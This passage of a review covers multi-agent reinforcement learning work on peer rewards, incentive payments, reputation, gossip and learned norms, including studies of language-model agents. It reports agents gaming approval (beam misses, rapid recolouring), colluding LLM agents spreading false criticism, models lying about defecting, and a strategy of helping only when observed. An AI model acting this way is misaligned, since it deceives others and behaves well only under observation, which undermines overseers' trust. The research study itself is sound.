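Gifts could only reward. Hostallero, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperation through Reward Reshaping based on Peer Evaluations*, had agents send each other blame as well as praise. After each step, every agent works out whether things went better or worse for it than it had expected:

evaluation = reward received + γ × value expected from here on − value expected before

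The agent sends this number to its peers, usually the agents it can observe. For example, if it expected to earn 3 from a partner's cooperation and got 0, it would send an evaluation of −3 (leaving aside any change in its future prospects). Each recipient keeps a running average of the evaluations that followed each of its actions, multiplies that average by a weight w and adds the result to its own reward.

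The researchers first tried this on the prisoner's dilemma, the standard two-player social dilemma. The table shows one agent's rewards before and after training with evaluations.

| The agent's choice | Partner cooperates: before | Partner cooperates: after | Partner defects: before | Partner defects: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 3.11 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Defect | 4 | 1.11 | 1 | −1.90 |

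Defecting originally earned an agent 1 more than cooperating, whatever its partner did. With praise and blame included, it earned 2 less. Blame caused nearly all of the change, lowering the reward for defecting by about 2.9, while praise raised the reward for cooperating by only about 0.1. Both agents learned to cooperate.

The method also did well with more agents. In one task, eight agents in a circle had to pass gems along until each had its target number, and both agents lost some reward on each transfer. Ordinary learners that already had enough gems had no reason to let more pass through. With evaluations, they had a reason to do so, and the group earned more than under any alternative tested. Sharing immediate rewards with neighbours worked worse, because it spread that loss without crediting the benefits that came later.

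The design protects the evaluations from the approval seeking they might otherwise encourage. Each agent has two networks. One chooses actions and learns from the reshaped reward. The other produces the evaluations and learns only from the agent's original reward, so praise from other agents isn't part of the standard it uses to judge them. When Hostallero and colleagues merged the two networks, agents in one hunting game learned to save their energy instead of catching prey. The researchers suggest that poor evaluations early in training may have biased later ones.

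But the agents had no opportunity to lie, because each sent its evaluation automatically. Each recipient accepted it with the weight the designers had chosen. Hostallero and colleagues describe their agents as willing to cooperate given an incentive. An agent free to choose its evaluations could instead blame its peers for anything that didn't suit it.

### Learning what to pay

Yang and colleagues' method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), gives each agent a second network that sets how much the agent pays each of the others, based on what they are doing. Payments can't be negative, so an agent can reward others but not fine them.

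Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble with this task because it credits an action only with what follows in the same episode. A payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, usually over many episodes. LIO therefore includes the recipient's learning in the calculation. Let η be the weights of the giver's payment network and θ the weights of the recipient's policy. Each round of training has three steps.

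1. The agents play an episode, and the recipient learns from its total reward, payments included. Its new weights are θ′ = θ + s × g(η), where s is the size of the learning step and g is the direction in which the rewards push the policy. Since the rewards include payments, g depends on η.
2. The agents play another episode with their updated policies, and the giver records J, its own earnings from the environment.
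3. The giver adjusts η to increase J − c × (total payments), where c sets how much it minds paying.

The third step uses the chain rule from calculus:

effect of η on J = (effect of η on θ′) × (effect of θ′ on J)

The giver multiplies two factors. The first is how a slightly different payment would have changed what the recipient learned, and the second is how that change would have affected the giver's earnings. With several recipients, the giver adds up the products. This requires fairly detailed knowledge of the other agents. In the basic version the giver has their exact policies, and in a decentralized version it estimates them from observed behaviour.

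Yang and colleagues tested LIO on a game called Escape Room, in which one of two agents must pull a lever, losing 1 point, so that the other can leave through a door and earn 10. Ordinary learners never reached the best possible total of 9, since neither agent had a reason to pull the lever. Ordinary learners given an extra action for rewarding each other succeeded only sometimes. LIO agents consistently came close to 9, and close to the best total of 8 in a version where two agents had to pull the lever for a third.

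In a small version of Cleanup, one LIO agent specialized in cleaning while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their combined reward was higher than that of ordinary learners or inequity-averse agents, and close to that of a pair run by a single controller trained on the pair's joint reward.

The harvester did not always limit its payments to real cleaning. The researchers periodically paired it with scripted partners, one that cleaned the waste and one that fired its cleaning beam and missed. At several points in the first 35,000 episodes, the harvester paid significantly more for real cleaning. After 40,000 episodes, it also paid for misses. By then its usual partner always cleaned successfully, so the harvester may have lost the ability to tell the two apart for lack of practice. An agent that had learned to satisfy such a payer could start firing the beam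 without cleaning anything.

### When a payment exploits its recipient

The prisoner's dilemma shows how payments can help and how they can go wrong. In the version Yang and colleagues used, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever the other agent does, so an agent will cooperate if it is paid over 1 more for cooperating than for defecting. The payer gains 2 when its partner cooperates. Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents will end up cooperating, but the proof leaves out the cost of paying.

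An LIO agent paired with an ordinary learner paid its partner to cooperate and then defected. Their joint return was about −3, better than the −4 they would have had if both had defected. Excluding the payments, though, the ordinary learner scored −3 instead of the −2 it would have received if both had defected.

Whether this counts as exploitation depends on what the payment is worth. If it were money, the ordinary learner would be doing paid work. In this experiment, though, the giver gave up nothing and the recipient couldn't spend the payment, which only changed what the recipient learned. The same is true of praise that counts as reward only because a designer has written it into the agent.

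In *Deception in Social Learning*, Chelărescu (2021) makes the general objection that agents able to shape each other's rewards have unusual access to each other's learning, and that a recipient may not realize its new policy is against its own interests. The review gives a hypothetical case in Harvest, where an agent with unlimited gifts rewards the others for exploring less and keeps most of the apples. Chelărescu counts both hiding one's intentions and convincing others that a bad strategy is good for them as deception. The LIO agent did neither in any obvious sense, since it rewarded others for cooperating and they did. A recipient can therefore lose out without being deceived.

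The review argues from possibilities more than from experiments on payments. Its most dramatic result involves a team of agents playing the video game StarCraft II. Their win rate fell from 98.9% to 0% after an attacker manipulated what one member observed. This shows how fragile a trained team can be, but the attacker interfered with observations, not rewards. Chelărescu also points out that most research on incentives uses groups of similar agents, where exploitation is least likely to appear. For example, two LIO agents cooperated with each other, but problems began when one was paired with a different kind of learner.

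Letting agents refuse incentives might help. LIO recipients can't, but Yang and colleagues suggest that a more intelligent agent might accept only some incentives, depending on how the giver behaves. Refusal would protect an agent only if it could tell harmful incentives from helpful ones. An agent that judges incentives by its total reward would have accepted the LIO agent's offer.

A more basic protection is to deduct the full payment from the giver's own reward. Suppose cooperating lowers the recipient's reward by 1 and raises the giver's by only 0.5. The giver won't offer more than 0.5, and the recipient won't accept less than 1, so there is no deal. If nothing is deducted, the giver can offer 1.1 and gain 0.5, while the pair's earnings from the game fall by 0.5. In the Cleanup experiment, each unit that an LIO agent paid counted as only 0.0001 against it. Yang and colleagues kept this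 penalty small because a larger one could drive payments to zero before either side had learned what they were for.

The successful cases didn't need this protection, because the action the giver wanted produced far more reward than the recipient lost by taking it. Pulling the lever reduced reward by 1 but made a reward of 10 possible, and cleaning the river let apples grow. The givers could also usually see who had done the work. Under these conditions, a giver that pursues its own interests also raises the joint return. But even a full price protects only the two parties to the deal. When a company pays an inspector for a favourable report, both may gain at the expense of everyone who relies on the report.

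### Payments since 2024

Later work has addressed some of these weaknesses. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), agents give away part of their own reward, which LIO agents do not do. An agent decides how much to give a partner by estimating how much worse or better its own prospects would have been if the partner had acted differently. This reverses the calculation by Jaques and colleagues, because the agent rewards others for their effect on it.

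*Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024) criticises most such systems because a payment goes straight into the recipient's learning, with no chance to respond. It has agents exchange acknowledgment tokens instead. In 2025, Ren and colleagues had agents learn how to rate their neighbours and found that cooperation increased without a central controller or a norm fixed in advance.

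*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) notes that earlier research treats gifts as numbers added to a reward, not as things the recipient needs for its task. A gift that helps with the task would be useful even to an agent whose designer gave no weight to approval.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) studies peer incentives in games whose rewards change. Such changes can easily stop a payment scheme from working. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a payment of 1.1 is enough to secure cooperation, but if all the payoffs doubled, the temptation to defect would be 2 and the same payment would fail.

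Another question is whether outsiders should allow these payments. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) models a population in which some members reward cooperators, some punish defectors, and others simply cooperate or defect. The model allows for institutions that discourage rewards between peers because such rewards may amount to bribery.

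## Agents that respond to one another's reputations

Payment usually comes from whoever stands to gain, but reputation can bring a reward from someone else. In indirect reciprocity, A helps B, others see or hear about it, and one of them later helps A. This can work among strangers who never meet again, because B does not have to return the favour.

### When a good record pays

Researchers often study indirect reciprocity with a donation game, in which a player can pay a cost c to give someone else a larger benefit b. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives the condition for cooperation to last:

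q > c/b

Here q is the probability of knowing another player's reputation. The condition follows from the payoffs in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes*. Suppose the benefit is 5, the cost is 1, and two players who meet each decide whether to help the other. Most players help unless they know that their partner is a defector, someone who never helps. Two helpers each earn 5 − 1 = 4. A defector who meets a helper gets 5 if the helper doesn't know its record and nothing otherwise, for an average of 5 × (1 − q). Helpers earn more if 4 is greater than 5 × (1 − q), so q must exceed 0.2. A defector averages 2.5 if helpers know its record half the time, but 4.5, more than the helpers' 4, if they know it one time in ten.

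This condition applies to a group that already cooperates. In a group of defectors, a lone helper loses 1 whenever it doesn't recognize its partner and never gets anything back. So universal defection can also persist, however good the records are.

### Judging those who refuse to help

The simplest record is an image score, which rises by one each time a player helps and falls by one each time they refuse. Others then help players whose score is positive. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes an experiment in which Swiss students could give up 2 francs so that another student would receive 4. The students played under pseudonyms and knew that the recipient couldn't repay them. In seven of the eight groups, students who received money had higher average scores than those who didn't.

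But image scoring penalizes the people who enforce it. Suppose Dan never helps anyone. When Ann refuses to help him, her score falls, so Carol refuses to help Ann. Ann could protect her score by helping Dan, but then Dan would face no consequences for his record. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* calls this the rule's "Achilles heel".

Standing rules fix the problem by taking the recipient's reputation into account. Everyone starts in good standing and loses it only by refusing to help someone in good standing, so Ann can turn Dan away without losing hers. Under a stricter rule, stern judging, people also lose good standing by helping someone in bad standing. The table compares these rules with a version of image scoring that has only two labels.

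| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps someone good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses someone good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps someone bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses someone bad | Bad | Good | Good |

Simple standing and stern judging are two of the "leading eight" rules. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* reports that these rules bring cooperation close to 100% once everyone adopts them.

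People don't seem to follow them closely. In another experiment Milinski describes, one member of each group had secret instructions never to help. Students who refused this person then lost help from others almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. They also made up for this by refusing other people less often. Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, asked people about everyday scenarios and found that they judged a justified refusal as neither good nor bad.

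Milinski's explanation is that standing requires too much information. To judge Ann's refusal, Carol has to know Dan's standing, which depends on whether his own refusals were justified, and so on back through earlier encounters. Not knowing about one of them can leave Carol unable to decide. An image score is a running total, so leaving out a few encounters seldom changes whether it is positive.

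### Why independent learners miss cooperation

Agents may not learn to cooperate even under a good rule for assigning reputations. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021), ten reinforcement learners played in random pairs, each choosing whether to give up 1 unit of payoff to help the other. Every agent had a public label, good or bad, which a central system updated by stern judging. When the help is worth 5 units to the recipient, models in which agents copy their successful peers predict about 70% cooperation. But the learners mostly defected, and did little better than under a rule that labelled everyone bad. Even when the help was worth 10 units, cooperation reached only about 40%.

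Early in training, the agents' choices don't yet depend on labels, so a good label brings no benefit and helping only lowers an agent's payoff by 1. Each agent also learns as if the others will go on behaving as they do now. It therefore learns to defect before the others have learned to reward a good label, and once everyone defects, no agent has a reason to want one.

Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to include fixed agents that helped only partners labelled good. Two in a group of ten were enough to make the learners cooperate reliably, and the learners came to follow the same rule. A rough calculation suggests why two might be enough. If the other learners ignore labels, a good label is worth 5 times the chance of meeting a fixed agent. With two fixed agents among nine possible partners, that is about 1.1, just above the cost of helping, but with one it is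 only about 0.6.

The second remedy was an introspective reward. Each agent's reward became a weighted average of its actual payoff and the payoff it would have received against a copy of itself. Two copies that help each other earn 4 each, while two that refuse earn nothing, so this reward favours helping. It raised cooperation to about 75% at best. The agents still had no information about what the labels meant, so some helped partners labelled good and others helped partners labelled bad. Either convention can support cooperation if everyone shares it, but a mixture can't reliably support it. Combining introspection with just 5% fixed agents raised cooperation to at least 90%.

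Cooperation was harder to achieve when a randomly chosen agent, rather than a central judge, labelled both players after each encounter. This agent earned nothing for judging well. On their own, the learners defected. When half the population were fixed agents, cooperation among the rest reached only about 30%. Adding introspection raised it to about 80%, and the learners then usually settled on the two-label form of image scoring, although stern judging was also available.

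Learners also struggle to connect an act with its eventual reward, because the act changes a reputation, which later affects the behavior of many different partners. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) designed an agent that models how others respond to reputations. It then works backwards through these models to estimate how each choice will affect its earnings, much as an LIO agent does with payments. In a population that already followed standing-type rules, this agent reached 99% of the full-cooperation benchmark. Several standard methods, and the one by Ren and colleagues, ended up treating every partner the same way. But the test placed only one learner in the population, so it doesn't show whether a group of such learners could establish those rules themselves.

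### A built-in concern for reputation

A designer can also avoid the wait for a good reputation to pay off by making reputation part of the reward. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, did this in Cleanup, and compared the agents with 120 people who played in groups of five. The intrinsic reward was:

−α × (shortfall below the group's average cleaning) − β × (excess above it)

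α averaged about 2.7 and β about 0.18, so a typical agent lost about 2.7 for each unit its recent cleaning fell below average and about 0.18 for each unit it rose above. The first penalty represents an aversion to having a worse reputation than one's peers, and the second an aversion to being taken advantage of.

Under this formula, agents who match the group's average lose nothing, even if nobody cleans. Suppose one agent's recent cleaning is 5 and the other four are at 0, so the average is 1. The cleaner loses about 0.7 and each of the others loses 2.7, so the agents who clean least lose the most. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, a later account of the experiment, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note that this part of the reward is never positive and, by the end of training, is small compared with the reward from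 apples. They think it mainly nudges the group into discovering cleaning, and don't regard it as a "pure taste for altruism".

In the identifiable condition, each person had a unique colour, and bars on the screen showed how much everyone had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike and people could see only their own bar. Each group played seven rounds in each condition. The researchers trained separate agents for each condition, and those in the anonymous condition received information only about cleaning by others nearby.

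| Group average per round | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | People, identifiable | People, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning | 422 | 299 | 396 | 337 |
| Points earned | 604 | 339 | 1,227 | 982 |
| Turn-taking score | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The totals for people and agents aren't directly comparable, because people played longer rounds in which apples grew faster. Still, the model correctly predicted the direction of each change, though it overestimated the size. Identifiability raised cleaning by 41% among agents and 18% among people, and it raised points by 78% among agents and 25% among people.

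The turn-taking score is 1 if all five members rotate through the river and 0 if the same member takes every turn. Identifiability raised the score by 0.19 among agents but only 0.04 among people, and neither group responded by dividing the river into territories. Hughes and colleagues suggest that taking turns is easier to learn, because a player in the orchard who sees a cleaner leave the river will soon notice the apples running out. Players who wander at random rarely stay in separate territories long enough to discover that dividing the river works.

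Reputation may not explain the whole effect on people. The bars also helped them see whose turn it was, and the colours made it easier to fine a particular free-rider. People did report more concern about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable (about 4.0 on a seven-point scale) than when they were anonymous (1.8). Hughes and colleagues don't claim that reputation must be the cause.

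Reputation is also unusually reliable in this model because the program measured each agent's cleaning directly. An agent couldn't improve its standing by firing the cleaning beam and missing, as it could have with the LIO harvester. The designers had also decided in advance that reputation would depend on cleaning.

### Spreading reputations by gossip

Most groups have no program that records what each member does, so the news has to spread from member to member. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) had agents form opinions of the others they could see, on a scale from −1 to 1, and average them with the opinions of agents within a set distance. Each agent's reward included its reputation, an average of recent opinions about it.

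Fifteen agents played a prisoner's dilemma in random groups of five. They cooperated in about 95% of rounds when they had reputations and defected when they didn't. How far gossip travelled made little difference, perhaps because the agents soon met most of the others anyway.

Gossip mattered more in Harvest. Ten agents with reputations each collected more than 110 apples on average, compared with about 50 for agents without reputations. Sharing opinions across the whole group produced the largest harvest but a less equal one. Agents could use the game's removal beam on someone with a bad reputation without harming their own. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation throughout the group may be attacked so often that it has little chance to recover. Local gossip kept most of the benefits without increasing inequality.

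These agents judged each other by fixed rules and always passed on their true opinions. Language models can choose what to say about others, and can lie.

### Language models that gossip

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports large differences between models in a donor game played over successive generations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents cooperated reliably, GPT-4o agents ended in mutual defection, and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents became only slightly more cooperative. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that this experiment gave agents centralized access to others' records and that the game had a fixed end. Self-interested players have no reason to help in a known last round, so they have no reason to protect their reputations in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

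Zhu and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 in a donation game with no fixed end. They told each agent to maximize its own long-term earnings. No pair met twice. After each encounter, the recipient could send the whole group a written message about the donor, in one of five tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism. Donors couldn't respond to a critical message with one about the recipient, whereas eBay sellers could once do this to buyers.

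| Model | Cooperation without gossip | Cooperation with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |

Donors became recipients in the next round, so a donor gave up c immediately to protect a benefit b one round later. Helping can therefore be worthwhile when γ × b is at least c, where γ is the discount factor. With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, γ would need to be at least 0.2, and the experiment used 0.99. Cooperation generally fell when the researchers lowered γ, especially among the last four models in the table, which Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models. In games with a known end, these models mostly defected even with gossip, while some of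 the chat models kept helping although it wasn't in their interest.

The researchers then added agents that abused the system. One kind always defected and said nothing, and the others helped it less as reports of its behaviour spread. A pair of colluding agents always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders, because they checked the gossip against their own experience and stopped helping agents that repeatedly defected. This defence needs enough honest reports and first-hand experience to compare, which a larger group of colluders could make scarcer.

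In another test, donors could report on their own conduct. Strong reasoning models mostly cooperated and told the truth. Some weaker models defected but claimed to have cooperated, which lowered their earnings in the long run.

The wording of the gossip also mattered. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told which number was good. Even when told, several models did worse than with full messages. Anastassacos and colleagues' learners had the same difficulty with labels that had no agreed meaning. Written complaints avoid this difficulty because agents can understand them without first agreeing on what a label means.

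### Cooperation that depends on being seen

Six models never helped without gossip, but all six helped most of the time with it. People can be strategic about their reputations too. In one experiment that Milinski reviews, people contributed more to a common fund when they would keep the same name in a later game than when they wouldn't. In another, contributions collapsed once players learned that their reputations would no longer matter. People also gave far less to UNICEF when nobody in their group could see the donation.

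Whether this is real cooperation depends partly on the definition. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* defines cooperation as accepting a loss to benefit someone else, whatever the motive. By that definition, an agent that cleans a river for its reputation is cooperating, and its motive makes no difference to how well the apples grow. The motive matters when nobody is watching, because an agent that cleans only for its reputation then has no reason to clean.

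In Cleanup, people still cleaned 85% as much when they were anonymous as when they were identifiable. Some of the anonymous cleaning may have been ordinary self-interest rather than cooperation that survives without an audience, because cleaning also helped the cleaner. People who cleaned a good deal while the rest of their group did little collected 150 apples on average, compared with about 110 for people in groups where everyone did little.

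People also showed little sign of forming a habit of cleaning under observation and keeping it up afterwards. Half the groups played the identifiable rounds first, and the order did not significantly affect how much people cleaned. The agents never switched conditions, so the experiment doesn't test whether agents trained under observation would go on cleaning without it.

An agent that can tell when others are watching has a further advantage. In the donation game with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, suppose others learn of half an agent's choices and the agent knows which half. If it helps only when others will learn of its choice, its public record is perfect. It receives 5 from every helper it meets and gives up 1 only half the time, for an average of 4.5, while an agent that always helps averages 4. The condition q > c/b does not protect against this strategy, because the agent's public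 record contains no refusals for others to know about.

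## Agents that learn a norm from public disapproval

Designers who tie reputation to cleaning must already know that the group needs cleaning. In Vinitsky and colleagues' Classifier Norm Model, the agents themselves settle which acts to punish, without a predefined list of good and bad ones. Each agent sees whom the others punish, learns to predict those punishments, and earns a small extra reward for punishing the same behaviour.

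The agents need to see each other's punishments but not each other's rewards. The researchers compare this to drivers honking at one another. Everyone can hear a horn, even though a company might refuse to reveal what its self-driving cars are trained to maximize and human drivers couldn't broadcast their feelings from moment to moment.

### Predicting what the group will punish

Agents show disapproval by zapping each other with a short-range beam. One zap freezes the target for 25 steps. If the target is zapped again within 50 steps, it loses 10 points and is removed from the game for a while. Whenever one agent has another in range, it can zap or hold back, and holding back counts as approval. All the agents receive a record of these decisions and of what the deciding agent could see each time.

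Each agent has a classifier, a separate neural network that looks at the scene just before a decision and outputs p, the probability of a zap. Training reduces the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are:

loss = −(1/M) × Σ [z × ln p + (1 − z) × ln(1 − p)]

The sum covers M opportunities to zap, and z is 1 if the agent zapped and 0 if it didn't. If p is 0.9, an opportunity adds about 0.1 to the sum if the agent zapped and about 2.3 if it didn't.

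The classifier then determines the agent's intrinsic reward:

- +α for zapping when p is at least 0.5
- −β for zapping when p is below 0.5
- 0 for holding back

This rewards an agent for joining in the group's disapproval, not for receiving approval. Agents have a simpler reason to comply with the norm, since they lose time and points when zapped.

### Two games with several ways to cooperate

In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share a field with 384 berry patches, each red, green or blue. Agents can replant a patch in another colour, and berries of a given colour grow faster the more of the field that colour covers. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other. The other half get 2 for green and 1 for any other.

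The table shows what these rules imply when the output of an evenly mixed field is set at one berry per agent and agents eat whatever colour they find.

| Field | Berries per agent | Points for agents that prefer red | Points for agents that prefer green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly mixed | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| All red | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| All green | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| All blue | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The agents face a start-up problem because planting is worthwhile only if enough of them plant the same colour. If one replants red patches blue while another replants blue patches red, their work cancels out. Once a colour is established, they face a free-rider problem, since each does better by eating while others plant.

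Clean Up with Startup Problem adds a second kind of pollution to the standard Cleanup game. Apples grow faster the more one kind outnumbers the other, and don't grow at all if agents clean both equally. The agents therefore have to settle on one kind to clean, and enough of them have to stop picking apples to clean it.

In both games, an agent takes on the colour of its latest work and can turn grey if it eats without working. In an earlier version of the berry game, even willing workers turned grey and looked like free-riders once the field was nearly all one colour, because there was little left to replant. Agents learned to avoid this by rapidly recolouring berries, which protected their own colour without improving the harvest. This was a small, unintended case of approval seeking. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped it by making the colours last longer in a nearly uniform field.

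### Better harvests without less punishment

The researchers ran the berry game 20 times and the cleaning game 10 times, comparing agents that used the Classifier Norm Model with ordinary reinforcement learners. When agents used the model, the leading berry colour covered more than half the field on average, and in the cleaning game they concentrated on one kind of pollution. They earned more than the ordinary learners in both games. These earnings subtract the points agents lost to punishment and exclude the intrinsic reward, so the increase didn't come from points for zapping.

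The total number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game. The improvement came from a change in whom the agents zapped. Agents can also use the beam to keep rivals away from food, which does nothing to encourage work. In the berry game, the new model widened the gap in zap risk between agents that had planted the leading colour and those that were grey or had planted the second most common colour. Agents could therefore learn that planting the leading colour was the safest choice.

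### How a group settles on blue

The model turns small accidents into firm rules. Zaps are rare, so the researchers average the loss separately over zaps and over decisions to hold back, which gives the two equal weight. A p above 0.5 therefore means that the scene is more typical of zaps than of restraint, not that most agents would zap.

Suppose that early in training, agents meet equal numbers of red and blue planters and, by chance, zap 3% of the red planters and 2% of the blue. A classifier that fitted these figures perfectly would give red planters a p of about 0.55 and blue planters about 0.44. In the berry game, where α is 0.2 and β is 0.4, every agent would then gain 0.2 for zapping a red planter and lose 0.4 for zapping a blue one. Agents would zap red planters more, which would make the classifiers more certain in the next round of training, and planting red would soon become dangerous.

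Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. It helps with the start-up problem, but it doesn't depend on which colour the agents like, and some groups settled on blue.

As the table shows, changing from blue to green would double the points of half the agents without reducing the points of the other half. No agent can make that change alone. A single green patch in a blue field would grow hundreds of times more slowly than the blue patches, and the agent that planted it would turn green and risk being zapped. The growth rule would therefore help keep the field blue even without a norm. Most groups changed little later in training, although the blue groups drifted slightly, perhaps because no agent preferred blue.

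The classifiers' accuracy would not reveal the problem, because a classifier that protects blue can be as accurate as one that protects red. The classifiers quickly became good at predicting zaps, partly because agents changed their zapping to match the predictions. They don't estimate what anyone wants, so this differs from cases where people enforce norms they privately oppose because they misjudge what others want.

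### What the model depends on

Vinitsky and colleagues tested which parts of the design mattered by changing them one at a time in the cleaning game, with ten runs for each version.

In the main experiments, the researchers stopped training the classifier early and kept it fixed. When they let it continue learning, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. They suggest two possible reasons. Agents still zapped some cooperators at random, so once most agents were cooperating, the classifier may have learned that the group punished cooperation. Or it may have forgotten how to recognize free-riding once there was little of it left to see.

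Agents that learned only from zaps they saw themselves did better than ordinary learners, but worse than when they had the public record. They had fewer examples to learn from, so they may have learned the norm less reliably.

The researchers also changed the intrinsic reward from +1 and −2 to +0.9 and −0.9. An apple is worth 1 point, so an agent could now profit by zapping against the norm if that won it an extra apple. Earnings fell slightly but stayed above those of ordinary learners.

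The model is also limited to learning norms whose violations leave a visible mark, because its classifier processes one image at a time. Vinitsky and colleagues can't fully explain how groups select a norm, and they say that in some games the model might lead groups to select only harmful ones.

### How a pointless rule can help

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) studies "silly rules", which bring no direct material benefit to anyone else when someone follows them. One example comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend hours a day making and repairing arrows, but on nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used only nine. One man who makes his arrows too long and decorates them with bright feathers is mocked.

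Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that members can tell from such rules whether their group still enforces its rules at all. They simulated groups of 100 agents in which each encounter involves a possible victim, a bystander and an outsider. The outsider obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher, meaning an agent that punishes violations, and breaks it otherwise. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys and loses 1 otherwise. If the rule is silly, the victim gets 0 either way. Before a small deduction for enforcement, membership is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers, and agents can leave if they expect to lose.

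Suppose a member believes that 60% of the others are punishers, based on the equivalent of only two observations. Meeting one non-punisher lowers the estimate to 40%, and the member may leave a group worth staying in. With the equivalent of 50 observations, the same meeting lowers the estimate only to 59%. Silly rules add encounters in which members can learn about each other without a victim losing anything.

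In one test, 60% of members were punishers, but members were unsure of this. When nine in ten encounters concerned silly rules, about 75% of groups survived the full 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. In another test, only 40% were punishers, so members were better off leaving. Groups with many silly rules broke up sooner than groups with few.

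These benefits depend on keeping the burden of enforcement low. Punishers lose a small amount of payoff in every encounter to show that they are willing to punish. When members already knew how many punishers there were, silly rules only added to this loss. When the loss was 0.02 per encounter, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, found a different benefit among reinforcement learners. Their agents collected berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 kinds was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent began to get only 1 point per berry. The delay made the cause hard to identify. Some groups had no rule, some had a rule against the poisonous berry, and some had both that rule and one against a harmless berry. When an agent broke a rule, the others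 saw it change colour, and any agent that zapped it gained a net 15 points.

Groups without a rule never learned to avoid the poison, and groups with both rules avoided it better than groups with only the useful one. The silly rule led to more violations and punishment at first. Later, groups with both rules ate fewer forbidden berries in total, even though they had twice as many kinds to avoid. Some groups with only the useful rule went back to zapping innocent agents, but groups with both rules did not.

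Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, attribute this to practice. To enforce a rule, an agent has to spot the offender, reach it and aim. Agents could practise these skills on either rule, because both kinds of offender looked alike and punishing them earned the same reward.

Each justified zap lowered the group's combined score by 20 points, and each zap at an innocent agent lowered it by 55. Groups with the silly rule scored higher than groups without it only in the middle of training, most clearly in the third and fourth tenths. The advantage tended to be larger when the poison was harder to identify, though not consistently. The experiment shows how a silly rule can support a useful one. It doesn't show that groups will adopt useful rules in the first place, because the designers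 wrote both rules and rewarded agents for enforcing them.

### Language models that face unwritten rules

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could learn a silly rule from disapproval alone. Two established agents discussed exam questions while following a hidden rule, such as including a certain symbol or writing "brimble" instead of "because". If a newcomer also followed the rule, they shared their reasoning with it. Otherwise they replied "No response."

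Newcomers that could only look back at the last ten debates mostly failed to learn the rule, even when they used a leading model. They did much better when a second model studied the group's messages and edited the newcomer's messages to match. But these newcomers also copied personal habits that nobody enforced, and those that followed the rule best copied the most habits.

The researchers then limited messages to 200 words and gave the established agents long-winded habits, such as starting with a sonnet. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest editing model, newcomers' accuracy and rule-following both fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues contrast this with children, who copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a downside. If newcomers can't tell a habit from a rule, one member's quirk could become a custom without anyone enforcing it.

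Language models may also punish the wrong behaviour. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) studied a game in which players contribute tokens to a common pot and can pay to punish each other. The option to punish raised people's last-round contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered language models' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Models that contributed more also received more punishment.

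Punishment can protect cheating. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which language-model agents could punish cheats and those who failed to punish cheats. When the researchers told the agents to be very bold and vengeful, in two of ten runs nearly all of them cheated and punished anyone who punished cheating.

### Conventions among language models

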